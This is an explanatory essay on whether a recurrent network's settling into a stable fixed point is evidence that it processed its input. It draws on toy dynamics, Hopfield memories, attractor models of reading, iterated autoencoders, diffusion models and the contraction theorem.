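# Does settling into a stable fixed point show that a recurrent network has processed its input?

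## What settling is, and what would count as processing

A recurrent neural network repeatedly applies the same update to its internal state. The state is a list of numbers, the activations of the network's units, and the update is a function learned in training. If the input stays fixed, the state often changes a great deal at first, then less, then hardly at all. This is called settling. Associative memories settle, and so do some image classifiers, puzzle solvers and language models.

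People stop working on a sum when they have done it, so a network that stops changing looks as if it has finished thinking. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) build on that reading in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. They train a looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, and read off its answer when its state stops changing. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) go further in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, hypothesising that networks generalise beyond memorised patterns because training gives them stable states that correspond to valid solutions.

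A network that has only learned to match how an input looks against old examples might settle as smoothly as one that processes the input. To find out whether a particular network does this, we first need definitions of "settling" and "processing" that an experiment could check.

### The update and its fixed points

Write h(t) for the state at step t and x for the input. The network then follows the rule

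h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

where F is the update. A fixed point is a state that F maps to itself, so a network that lands on one stays there.

The smallest useful example is a network whose state h is a single number, updated to 0.5h + x at each step, where x is the input. If x = 3 and h starts at 0, the next states are 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and 5.8125. They approach 6, which is the fixed point because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. The distance to 6 halves at every step. The same happens from a start of 100, which gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and 11.875. Every starting state converges to 6, so the basin of attraction of this fixed point (all the starting states that converge to it) is the whole number line. For a general x the fixed point is 2x, so one could say that this network doubles its input.

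Changing the number in front of h changes the behaviour, though a fixed point exists in every row below.

| Update, with x = 3 | Fixed point | States from a start of 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5h + x | 6 | 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 | settles from one side |
| −0.5h + x | 2 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 | settles, overshooting each time |
| −h + x | 1.5 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | repeats for ever |
| 2h + x | −3 | 3, 9, 21, 45 | runs away |

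A fixed point is stable, and counts as an attractor, if the state returns to it after a small disturbance. Each step multiplies a disturbance by the number in front of h, so that number determines whether the point is stable. In a network with many units, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian replaces that number. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks disturbances in particular directions, and the largest of their absolute values is the spectral radius. If the spectral radius is below 1 at a fixed point, small disturbances die out, but large ones may push the state into another basin.

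The third row shows a state that circles without coming to rest. Realistic networks can also have a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that the network enters instead of stopping. Movahedi and colleagues saw similar behaviour: on some inputs, their network's state stayed within a small region but never converged. They explain that this can happen when an eigenvalue has a real part below 1 but an absolute value of 1 or more. Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only part of the way towards F's output. With half-strength damping, the new state in the third row is the average of h and 3 − h, which is 1.5 for any h, so the network comes to rest in one step.

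Damping changes neither F nor the fixed points. A network with the same trained weights can therefore settle or fail to settle depending on the step size an engineer picks. This is a reason to be a little wary of treating settling as a sign of what the weights have learned.

The existence of a fixed point requires even less. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) keep the state of a looped network on a sphere and prove that a fixed point exists, using only continuity and the fact that the input is fed in repeatedly. The proof needs no assumption about training, so it also covers networks with random weights. Some other designs guarantee that the network settles as well as that a fixed point exists. They do this by using a contraction, an update that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, as 0.5h + x does.

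### Where the input enters and where the answer comes out

An input can reach a recurrent network in two ways. It can set only the starting state, or it can enter every update, which engineers call input injection. The difference strongly affects what we can infer from a settled state. Suppose the toy network receives 3 as its starting state and then runs on 0.5h alone. Its states are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching 0. They would approach 0 from any other starting state too, so the settled state holds no information about the input.

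When a network has more than one attractor, the state it settles into can depend on where it started. Suppose that at each step the state moves halfway towards 1 if it is positive and halfway towards −1 if it is negative. A start of 0.2 gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and converges to 1, while a start of −0.2 converges to −1. The settled state records only whether the input was positive or negative.

Memory models in the tradition of the Hopfield network, whose stored patterns are meant to be attractors, have mostly used the input in this way. In *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, Betteti, Bullo and Baggio (2024) argue that researchers have largely neglected external inputs, and they propose a model in which the input acts on the connections between units during retrieval. In the follow-up, *Memory flows* (2026), the input controls which memories exist as resting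 states and which of them are stable. The recent puzzle-solving networks of Movahedi and colleagues and of Zela and colleagues start from a random state and receive the puzzle again at every step, so all the information about the puzzle in the final state came in through injection.

The network's answer is distinct from its state. The readout, the part of the network that turns the state into an answer, may discard most of the information in the state. Suppose a network updates its state h to 0.5h + x, and its readout reports whether the state exceeds 4. With x = 3, the readout gives "yes" from the second step onwards, long before the state stops changing.

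The opposite can also happen, because convergence tests accept a state that is still changing slightly. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), a study of a looped language model named Huginn, counts a token (a word or piece of a word) as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent in a step. Under that rule, the toy network stops at about 5.91. A readout that reports whether the state exceeds 5.95 would give "no" at that point, but "yes" one step later and at the fixed point.

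In Huginn, tokens of the same text converge at different depths, and later tokens sometimes converge before earlier ones. Zela and colleagues halt only when the slowest token has passed their convergence test, reasoning that a few unconverged tokens may be the decisive ones. Whether the network counts as settled therefore depends on the threshold and on how one combines the results for individual tokens.

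Experiments show that a settled state and a correct answer do not always occur together. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes questions that a recurrent language model answers correctly at every depth while its state keeps changing, and others that it answers correctly at one depth and incorrectly at the next. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) writes three requirements as separate equations: the state approaches a resting state, the update leaves that resting state unchanged, and the resting state decodes to the right answer. The first two can hold without the third, so a settled answer can be wrong. A stable state that decodes to a wrong answer is called a spurious fixed point, a term also used in associative memory research for a stable pattern that nobody stored. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) maps a Sudoku puzzle for which a right and a wrong fixed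 point lie near each other, and the state goes to whichever is closer.

### Tests for processing

A correct answer doesn't show that the network processed its input, because the network could have reached it by surface matching. Surface matching relies on resemblance to stored examples or on local cues, without using the structure that makes the answer correct. Processing means transforming the input so that the network's state contains the information the answer depends on, and using that information to produce the output.

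Suppose a network must output the number of apples Anna has left if she starts with 3, buys 4 more and eats 2. The correct answer is 5. If the network processes the problem, five things should be true.

1. The answer survives changes of surface that leave the problem the same. Anna becomes Omar, the apples become pears, and the answer is still 5.
2. The answer changes when a small change of surface alters the problem. Put "finds" in place of "eats" and it becomes 9.
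3. The state carries intermediate results. At some point it holds 7, the number of apples before Anna eats any. Researchers look for such things with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the state.
4. Altering an intermediate result alters the output to match. If someone overwrites the 7 with an 8, the answer should become 6. A deliberate change of this sort is an intervention.
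5. Success extends beyond the training range. A network that trained on numbers up to 12 can also do the sum with 40 apples.

None of these tests is enough alone. A network that always outputs 5 would pass the first test on this problem, so the second is needed too. A probe can succeed just because the state still contains the input. In the toy network, for example, halving the settled state recovers x exactly. Failure at larger numbers is weaker evidence than success, since a network might do real arithmetic up to 12 and lack the capacity for more.

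Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that any system that predicts data well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. Finding such a correlate therefore does not show that the system represents the thing. Following recent philosophical work, they also require that the state play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and that this role explain why the system succeeds. Their example is a direction in the state of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the direction affects the output, but the intervention is blunt. Changing a 7 to an 8 and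 getting exactly 6 would be better evidence, because general disruption could hardly produce such a specific result.

We should also expect mixed results. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain sophisticated mechanisms alongside memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb, and that the useful question is which of these performs a given task. For example, the same network might process small sums but match large ones.

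"Understanding" is a stronger word than "processing". Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding of concepts, of the current state of the world, and of the principles that unify many facts, and they think that findings about the internals of language models support describing the models as having all three. A network that fails all the tests above is a poor candidate for understanding anything. But passing them establishes understanding only on an account like Beckmann and Queloz's, which holds that understanding consists in grasping connections. A philosopher who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience could accept every experimental result and still deny that the network understands.

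### Why look inside at all

Tests that change the wording or use larger numbers require only a network's inputs and outputs. If a network passes every test of this kind, examining its internals as well may seem excessive.

The classic reason for doing so comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a machine that takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. Anyone could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, and a huge team of programmers records every string in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the interrogator types a first sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine searches for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

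This machine would respond sensibly to anything the interrogator could type, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that behaviour, actual or potential, does not suffice for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour matters too. He accepts that Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour disqualify a system.

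The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. Block assumes roughly 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, so an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences gives 10^1500 possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right as philosophy, but it helps less with real networks, which have limited memory and face inputs that nobody listed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a multiplication table running from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. Testing a network on a wide enough range of new inputs will therefore reveal whether it is only looking up answers.

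It may not catch a mixture, such as the more feasible hybrid Block also describes. That hybrid combines a smaller store of recorded conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which picked out key words and turned them into questions. It is much closer to what people fear a trained network might be. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses Block's original machine, now generally known as Blockhead.

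*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, rejects the argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence and that its inner process is irrelevant. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) takes a middle position: behavioural tests can reveal inner processes if researchers aim them at specific mechanisms in enough detail. The dispute is less pressing for trained networks, because researchers can read and change every number in the state and so have little reason to restrict themselves to outputs. Block also admits that he cannot say what the "richness" of intelligent processing consists in. Probes and interventions do not answer that question either, but they can show whether a particular intermediate result exists and whether the network uses it.

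### From settling to processing, and back

Block's argument also applies to settling. Let T(x) be a table that holds the right answer for every listed input and 0 for all others, and let the update be 0.5h + 0.5T(x). The fixed point is T(x), and from any start the distance to it halves at each step, as in the first example. This is also true for unlisted inputs, where the state settles on 0. Someone who sees only the shrinking changes cannot tell this table from a network that works out the answer.

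So settling does not logically imply processing, but it might still be evidence of it. It is evidence to the extent that networks that process their input settle more often, or in a recognisably different way, than networks that match surface features. If the design makes every network settle whatever its weights, settling is no evidence of processing. If a network settles when it could have failed to, that may be some evidence, but how much has to be determined from particular cases.

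Huang and colleagues offer the best current argument that settling is good evidence of processing. They measure the residual, the size of the difference between a state and the next state the update produces, and on their Sudoku and maze tests smaller residuals went with fewer errors. They also analyze when to expect this. If a network has no correct attractor for a problem, more steps bring it to rest without improving the answer. It may also have both correct and spurious attractors, or a correct one with so narrow a basin that the state seldom reaches it. Settling reliably means getting closer to the solution only where the correct attractor is broad and stable, which they treat as something training has to bring about. Even then, settling correlates with right answers, which the table T also gives, so the correlation doesn't by itself show processing.

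The converse inference, from processing to settling, also fails in principle, so a network whose state never comes to rest may still have processed its input. Suppose a network solves its problem correctly and settles, and we add one unit that flips between 0 and 1 at every step, with no connection to the other units or to the readout. The state now never settles, but the answers are the same as before. Huang and colleagues allow for such cases by counting small repeating sets of states as attractors alongside fixed points. A researcher who measured only the part of the state that the readout uses would still find that this network settles.

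## Associative memories that settle on a stored pattern

An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole stored item from a part of it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) uses the example of a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The cue "& Wannier, (1941)" should bring back both authors, the journal and the page, and an ideal memory would retrieve them even from the misspelling "Vannier". Hopfield proposed that a network could do this by settling. The stored items are attractors, the cue is the starting state, and the answer is the state in which the network comes to rest. Settling is all that such a network does with a cue, so if settling is a sign of processing anywhere, we might expect it to be one here.

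### Hopfield's network

Each unit in the network takes the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield's own units were 1 or 0, but the mathematics is simpler with +1 and −1.) To store a pattern, one adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in the pattern, and subtracts 1 if they have different values. Storing a second pattern means doing the same again on top of the first. In symbols, the weight between units i and j is

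W(i,j) = sum over the stored patterns of p(i) × p(j)

and no unit has a connection to itself. The weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i.

During recall, the units update one at a time in random order. A unit's field is the sum of every other unit's value multiplied by the weight between the two units. The unit becomes +1 if its field is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

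To explain why this always comes to rest, Hopfield defined a quantity called the energy:

E(x) = −½ × sum over all i and j of W(i,j) × x(i) × x(j)

When unit i changes its value, the energy falls by the change in x(i) times the field on unit i. This product is positive because a unit only changes in the direction of its field, so every change lowers the energy. The network therefore can never return to a state it has left, and since it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

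The argument requires symmetric weights. The field on unit i depends only on the weights coming into i, while the energy depends on the weights in both directions. If the weights in the two directions differ, a unit can follow its field and still raise the energy.

The proof does not require the weights to store anything, so random symmetric weights would guarantee settling just as well. Even symmetry matters less in practice than the proof suggests. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units that stored no memories, choosing the weight in each direction between two units separately at random from −1 to 1. The most common outcome was a stable state, though some networks cycled between two states or wandered within a small region. When he started one such network 50 times, every run ended in one of two or three ways.

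### A network of four units

A four-unit network is small enough to check completely. Suppose it stores the single pattern p = (1, 1, −1, −1). Its weight matrix is pp^T minus the identity, so the weights are +1 between the first two units and between the last two, and −1 between units from different pairs.

Suppose the network starts at (1, 1, 1, −1), which differs from p only at the third unit. The field on that unit is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so when its turn comes it changes to −1, and the state becomes p. The fields on the other three units already match their values, so the order of updates doesn't matter.

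There are 16 possible starting states. For ten of them, the number of units that match p determines the final state. The other six are ties, in which two units match p and two don't, and the final state depends on the order of updates.

| Agreements with p | Number of starts | Energy | Where the state ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −6 | p |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | p or its opposite, depending on which unit updates first |
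| 1 | 4 | 0 | the opposite of p |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | the opposite of p |

In the six ties, every unit's field opposes its present value, so the first unit to update flips. From (1, −1, 1, −1), updating the first unit gives (−1, −1, 1, −1), which agrees with p in only one unit and settles on the opposite of p. Updating the second unit instead gives (1, 1, 1, −1), which settles on p. The network therefore settles on one of the two patterns even though the cue favours neither.

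The opposite pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is a spurious fixed point because nobody stored it. It arises because the storage rule records only which pairs of units are equal. The same pairs are equal in p and its opposite, so storing either pattern produces the same weights. Someone who studied the network's energy, its basins and every path through its states still couldn't tell which pattern was stored.

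If all four units update at once instead of in turn, each tie flips to its opposite and back indefinitely. Pham (2026) notes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that simultaneous updates can cause such oscillations in Hopfield networks generally, because the energy no longer has to fall. As with damping, whether a network with the same weights settles depends on how an engineer chooses to run the updates.

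The four-unit network counts the cue's agreements with p, which is surface matching. This isn't a failure, because the task is to find the stored pattern that the cue resembles. But it means a network can settle perfectly while doing nothing except matching.

### Mixtures and the limit on storage

Storing several memories in one set of weights creates new kinds of spurious fixed point. For example, a network of 20 units in four blocks of five can store three patterns. Pattern A is −1 in the second block and +1 everywhere else. Pattern B has its −1s in the third block, and pattern C has them in the fourth. All three patterns are stable.

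The state with +1 everywhere is also stable. It agrees with each of the three patterns on 15 of the 20 units. In the second block, A pushes every unit towards −1, but B and C each push it towards +1 with the same strength, so the net push is towards +1. Two patterns likewise outweigh the third in the third and fourth blocks, and all three push towards +1 in the first. If any one unit flips, its next update flips it back. This is a mixture state, a blend of stored patterns that is itself an attractor. Pham reports that many of the spurious states in Hopfield's model are mixtures of a few memories.

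Similar memories can also merge. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made one of them a near copy of another. Both were usually stable when they differed on 30 units, but they often fused into one stable state when they differed on only 10.

Interference between stored patterns limits how many the network can hold. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes a part of the field on each unit that supports the unit's value, and the other patterns add what is effectively random noise. With 10 memories in 100 units, Hopfield's formulas give a supporting part of 50 and noise of typical size 21. The noise therefore outweighs the support at about 0.9 per cent of units, so a memory has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being stable in all 100 units. In his simulation the chance was 60 per cent. With 5 memories, nearly all were stable. With 15, about half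 drifted to resting states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to something quite different.

Hopfield concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N random patterns before recall breaks down. Amit and colleagues later derived a limit of about 0.14N, according to Pham, and found that just past it all the memories become irretrievable together. This limit comes from the storage rule, and Elizabeth Gardner showed that the best possible weights could hold up to 2N uncorrelated patterns. In later designs called dense associative memories, the energy falls much more steeply as the state approaches a stored pattern, and capacity can grow exponentially with N.

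An overloaded Hopfield network has lost all its memories, but it still settles from every starting state because its weights are still symmetric. Monitoring only whether the state stops changing would not reveal the loss.

Even a dense memory need not settle on a single stored pattern. Pham describes a version in which a parameter called the inverse temperature controls how sharply the network separates its memories. At high values the resting state is one stored pattern, but at lower values it can be an average of several similar patterns or of all the stored patterns.

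### Does settling show that a cue is familiar?

People often know that they recognise a face before they can say whose it is. Early researchers on associative memory looked for something similar in networks, and Hopfield listed "familiarity recognition" among the abilities that his network had without anyone designing them in. Pentti Kanerva, who developed a different kind of associative memory, proposed that convergence shows whether a cue is familiar, because a cue close to a stored pattern leads quickly to a resting state, while a cue far from every stored pattern does not.

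Kanerva's proposal can only work in a memory whose state sometimes fails to converge. Hopfield's network converges from every starting state, so convergence alone gives no information about the cue. The state it settles in does not reliably show that the cue was familiar either. Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended on one of the five patterns or their opposites, which he also counted as memories. Another 5 per cent ended very close to one, and 10 per cent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Because the random starting states were not cues for anything, it would have been wrong to treat settling as recognition in nearly all of these runs, especially the 85 per cent that looked like successful recall.

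Hopfield's own claim about familiarity was more careful, and he described two signals. The first uses a threshold that each unit's field must exceed before the unit switches on. With units that are 1 or 0, the state in which every unit is 0 is always stable. The network seldom reaches this state when the threshold is zero, but raising the threshold makes the network likely to settle there when a cue does not sufficiently resemble any stored pattern. The network then settles for familiar and unfamiliar cues alike, but the state it reaches distinguishes them, because the designer has in effect reserved the all-zero state for unfamiliar cues.

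The second signal appears even in a network too overloaded to recall anything. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, far beyond capacity, and none of them was stable. He then counted how many units changed shortly after the start. Unfamiliar states set off more changes than stored ones, enough to tell the two apart most of the time. His noise formula implies that in a stored pattern about 38 of the 100 units would have a state that doesn't match their summed input, and so would change when updated, compared with 50 in a random state. This evidence of familiarity is in the first few updates and is gone by the time the network settles.

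Researchers have also tried to separate stored patterns from spurious states. Energy distinguishes only some of them. In the 20-unit example, patterns A, B and C have an energy of −170 and the mixture has −120, so a rule that accepted only states at −170 or below would reject the mixture, but it would accept the opposite of A, which has the same energy as A. Hopfield and colleagues proposed unlearning, which raises the energy of spurious states so that the network visits them less. Pham says that it takes a lot of computation and in practice doesn't remove all of them. Unlearning also doesn't label the spurious states that remain, so a user still can't tell whether the network has settled on a stored pattern or a spurious state.

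### Networks that settle on meanings

In Hopfield's network, the cue is a corrupted copy of the pattern to be retrieved. A network that maps a word's spelling to its meaning has a harder task, because words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. "Cat" looks like "cot" but is closer in meaning to "dog".

These networks learn their weights by training, so the energy argument no longer guarantees that they settle. In *Fixed Point Analysis for Recurrent Networks*, Simard, Ottaway and Ballard (1988) studied a training method that assumes the network will converge to a stable fixed point and uses that point to calculate weight corrections. They showed by experiment that the assumption can fail, but when it held, training built stable fixed points corresponding to the input patterns.

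Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a recurrent network to produce the meanings of written words. The input represents the letters, and the output is a list of numbers representing features of the meaning, such as whether the thing is an animal or a food. The letters alone produce only a rough version of the right list. A group of clean-up units receives this rough version and sends signals back to the output units, and this loop repeats until the list is exact. The meaning of each known word is therefore an attractor.

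They built the network to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients with it make semantic errors, such as reading RIVER as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). Virtually all known patients also make visual errors, confusing words that look alike. This was puzzling because one might expect damage to letter processing to cause the visual errors and damage to the processing of meaning to cause the semantic ones.

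Hinton and Shallice damaged the trained network in different places and gave it words to read. Sometimes it settled on the meaning of a different word that was close in meaning to the one it was given but looked nothing like it. Many errors were mixed, with the output matching a word similar in both meaning and appearance. They were surprised that damage near the output sometimes caused purely visual errors. Damage to virtually any part of the network produced the combination of errors found in deep dyslexia.

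A fault in the part of the network that handles meaning can produce an error that looks like misread letters. Words with similar spellings tend to produce similar rough meanings, so "cat" and "cot" may start near each other in the space of meanings, and the clean-up loop has to move them to separate attractors. Damage to the loop shifts the boundaries between the attractors' basins, so a starting point that used to fall just inside the basin of "cat" may now fall inside that of "cot".

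When the damaged network settles on "ocean", it reaches exactly the meaning it would reach for the word OCEAN. The clean-up loop turns any rough meaning that falls in a basin into the exact meaning stored there, even if it is the wrong basin. Settling on an exact meaning is therefore evidence that the loop is working, but little evidence that the network read the word correctly.

The errors are better evidence of processing. If the network had lost all information about RIVER, we would not expect it to end at "ocean" more often than at "spoon". With severe damage, the network could no longer produce the right word, but its state still allowed a forced choice between categories, so information about the word's category had survived. The forced choice resembles a probe, and the damage is a crude intervention. Both work only because the experimenters knew which word they had shown.

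Undamaged networks also make errors. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) gave degraded words to a network of this type, and it reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors that people make when reading such words. They attribute the pattern to the attractors the network develops as it learns to map spellings to meanings, and suggest that normal adult reading may also involve attractors. If so, settling on a wrong word would be a normal by-product of a system that reads fairly well.

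### Autoencoders applied repeatedly

An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its input. This task doesn't require recurrence, but the output has the same form as the input, so one can feed it back into the network repeatedly. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) did this in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, using networks with many more adjustable weights than they needed to fit their training images.

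A ten-layer autoencoder trained on 500 small photographs learned to reproduce them almost perfectly, so each photograph was very nearly a fixed point. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at every photograph were all below 1 in absolute value, so all 500 photographs were attractors. Applying the network repeatedly to a damaged photograph often restored the original, even when half the image was corrupted. When a damaged photograph fell outside the original's basin of attraction, the network produced a different training photograph, usually one with similar content.

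Unlike Hopfield's network, this design does not guarantee that training examples become attractors. The researchers proved that infinitely many settings of the weights in a simple network reproduce a training example exactly without making it an attractor. They also derived what training does in the special case of a network with one hidden layer and one training example. The largest eigenvalue at the example is then v × φ′(v) / φ(v), where φ is the function that each hidden unit applies to its input and v is a number that training determines. In their worked example, v is about 0.929 and the eigenvalue is about 0.263, so each application of the network shrinks a small disturbance to about a quarter of its size.

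Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, analysed very wide networks trained on several examples. The largest eigenvalue fell below 1 as the norm of the inputs (the overall size of the numbers that encode an example) increased. Whether a picture becomes an attractor can therefore depend on how its pixels are scaled.

These autoencoders settle because of their training, and could have failed to settle without it. Their settling is evidence of memorisation, although in such a situation it might have been evidence of processing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for spurious attractors in the network trained on 500 photographs by starting it from 40,000 photographs it had never seen and 20,000 images of random noise. Every attractor they reached, from either kind of image, was a training photograph.

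A similar network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits shows how settling can remove information. Applying the network once to a digit outside its training set can produce an output that looks much like that digit. Reapplying it to each output until the state stops changing produces one of the 2,000 training digits, which is a worse copy of the new digit than the first output was.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also compared the photograph network with a nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the training image closest to the input pixel by pixel. The two recovered damaged images at very similar rates. The researchers conjectured from this that in networks with many inputs, the basins of attraction are closely related to the regions defined by a nearest-neighbour rule, although the two looked quite different in a two-dimensional example they plotted. If the conjecture is right, the photograph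 network is close to pure surface matching. The input sets only its starting state, and without input injection a network can only settle into one of a set of isolated fixed points that are the same for every input.

Settling isn't needed for memorisation either. The same researchers trained a network to map each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* to the next frame, and the last frame back to the first. Started from random noise, the network ends up playing the whole film in a loop. Its state never stops changing, yet it has memorised its training data as thoroughly as the network that settles. Storing examples as a cycle also took fewer layers. A network needed 31 layers to store 99 of 100 digits as separate attractors, while a network with a single hidden layer of the same width stored all 100 as one cycle.

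In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) studied both autoencoders that memorise and autoencoders that generalise. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. Fumero and colleagues repeatedly decoded and re-encoded the list until it stopped changing.

They trained 30 autoencoders on sets of small images, compressing each image into a list of between 2 and 512 numbers. For each autoencoder they found the attractors reached from training images, decoded them, and measured how closely each resembled its nearest training image. The networks with the shortest lists, of 2 to 16 numbers, had attractors that closely matched training images, and they reproduced new images poorly. Networks with longer lists had attractors that matched particular training images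 less closely, and they reproduced new images better. The networks in both studies settled, but memorisation here came from lists that were too short, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues found it in networks with a large surplus of weights.

A similar change occurred as a single network trained on handwritten digits. At the start, all inputs led to one attractor. Early in training, the attractors resembled training images. Later they became more numerous and less like particular images, while the error on new digits fell. Fumero and colleagues also found that various standard image networks are contractive before training, which they attribute partly to how initial weights are usually chosen. An untrained network can therefore settle more uniformly than a trained one, because it can send every input to the same attractor.

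They then compared starts from real images with starts from random noise. As training went on, the two sets of attractors became more alike, so the final state became less useful for telling whether the input had been a digit or noise. The paths to the attractors, however, became easier to tell apart. The average distance between the states along each path and the nearest attractor of the training data separated noise from digits increasingly well. In Hopfield's overloaded network, too, familiarity showed in how the state moved rather than in where it settled.

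The method also worked on a large image network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Fumero and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, and it wrongly accepted between 26 and 30 per cent of images from four other collections. A comparison method, which measured distance to training images without applying the network repeatedly, wrongly accepted between 35 and 100 per cent. That method averaged over 2,000 neighbours, and a version using fewer might have come closer. Because the threshold still let through more than a quarter of the unfamiliar images, the path is a useful but unreliable clue to whether an image is familiar.

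### When nobody stored the attractor

An attractor that nobody stored, so far counted as a mistake, can also be a successful generalisation. Suppose patterns A, B and C in the 20-unit network are damaged copies of one original, +1 everywhere, each with a different block of five units flipped, and the network receives only these copies. The weights and the mixture state are the same as before, and only the origin of the patterns differs. But the mixture state is now the original pattern, which the network has recovered from copies that each had a quarter of their units wrong.

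*Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) extends this to structured data by building every stored example from a shared set of features, much as one might draw many faces from a limited stock of eyes, noses and mouths. When there are few examples, they are attractors, but when there are many, beyond the usual storage limit, the features become attractors even though none was stored on its own. In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj and colleagues (2024) found that the network also develops attractors for new examples made from the same features. They explain these as spurious states that mix learned features, as the older network mixes memories, and some of these mixtures are examples the network has never received.

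This is better evidence of processing than anything in the autoencoder with 500 photographs. A network that only compared cues with stored examples would have no resting state at an example it had never received. However, the evidence comes from the comparison with unseen examples, which the researchers could make because they had built the examples and knew the features.

*Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise in small steps. If such a model fitted a finite training set perfectly, the energy that guides its steps would have nearly the same formula as the energy of a dense associative memory that stores the training images. Generating an image would then be an attempt at recall. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) accordingly describes generalisation as a failure to store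 all the data points.

To look for spurious states, Pham and colleagues trained models on four image datasets, using 38 training-set sizes for each, from two images to the full dataset. From each model they generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They counted a generated image as memorised if it nearly matched a training image. They counted it as spurious if it nearly matched another generated image but no training image, because repeated arrival at the same new image suggests an attractor. They counted the rest as generalised.

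With small training sets, the models mostly reproduced their training images. As the sets grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes. One model, whose training set contained shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none, repeatedly generated the same shirt with one sleeve. This image is new and combines features of the training images, but it is a mistake, which shows that an attractor can be new and stable without being a good generalisation.

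The researchers also tried to characterise the three kinds of image without the counting procedure, which requires the training set and a large sample of outputs. They estimated the size of each basin by adding noise to an image and checking how much the model could remove and still return to that image. Memorised images had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, but Pham's later account of this work reports that the basins of memorised images shrink towards the size of the spurious ones as the training set grows. The curvature of the energy around an image, roughly how steep the sides of its basin are, did not separate the kinds consistently at every size of training set. During the transition, spurious images had the lowest energy of the three, the reverse of what the 20-unit example would suggest. Selecting the resting states with the lowest energy would therefore have favoured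 images that matched nothing in the training set.

Generalised images had almost no basins. Pham and colleagues illustrate why with training points that lie on a circle. With two points, the model's low-energy states are those points. With nine, a few new isolated low points appear. With 1,000, the low-energy states form a continuous ring, and the model can produce any point on it without being pulled towards a particular one. In these models the pull towards isolated resting points weakened as generalisation improved, so an isolated attractor that nobody stored is at best an early sign of generalisation. Pham and colleagues say explicitly that the experiments do not prove that such spurious states cause generalisation.

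## Image classifiers and equilibrium models that settle by construction

Hopfield's network settles because its weights are symmetric, and its input only sets the starting state. Engineers have since designed networks that receive the input at every step and still settle, whatever the input is. Some classify images and others predict text. A theorem about the update guarantees that they settle, so we can check whether any of the theorem's assumptions concern the task.

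### The contraction theorem

An update F is a contraction if there is a number q below 1 such that, for a fixed input x and any two states g and h,

|F(g, x) − F(h, x)| ≤ q × |g − h|

where the bars stand for distance. The contraction theorem, due to the mathematician Stefan Banach, says that F then has exactly one fixed point h*, and that the state approaches it from every start. It also limits how far away the state can be after t steps:

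|h(t) − h*| ≤ q^t / (1 − q) × |h(1) − h(0)|

The bound holds because each step is at most q times as long as the one before it, so the remaining steps have a total length of no more than the right-hand side. F cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together.

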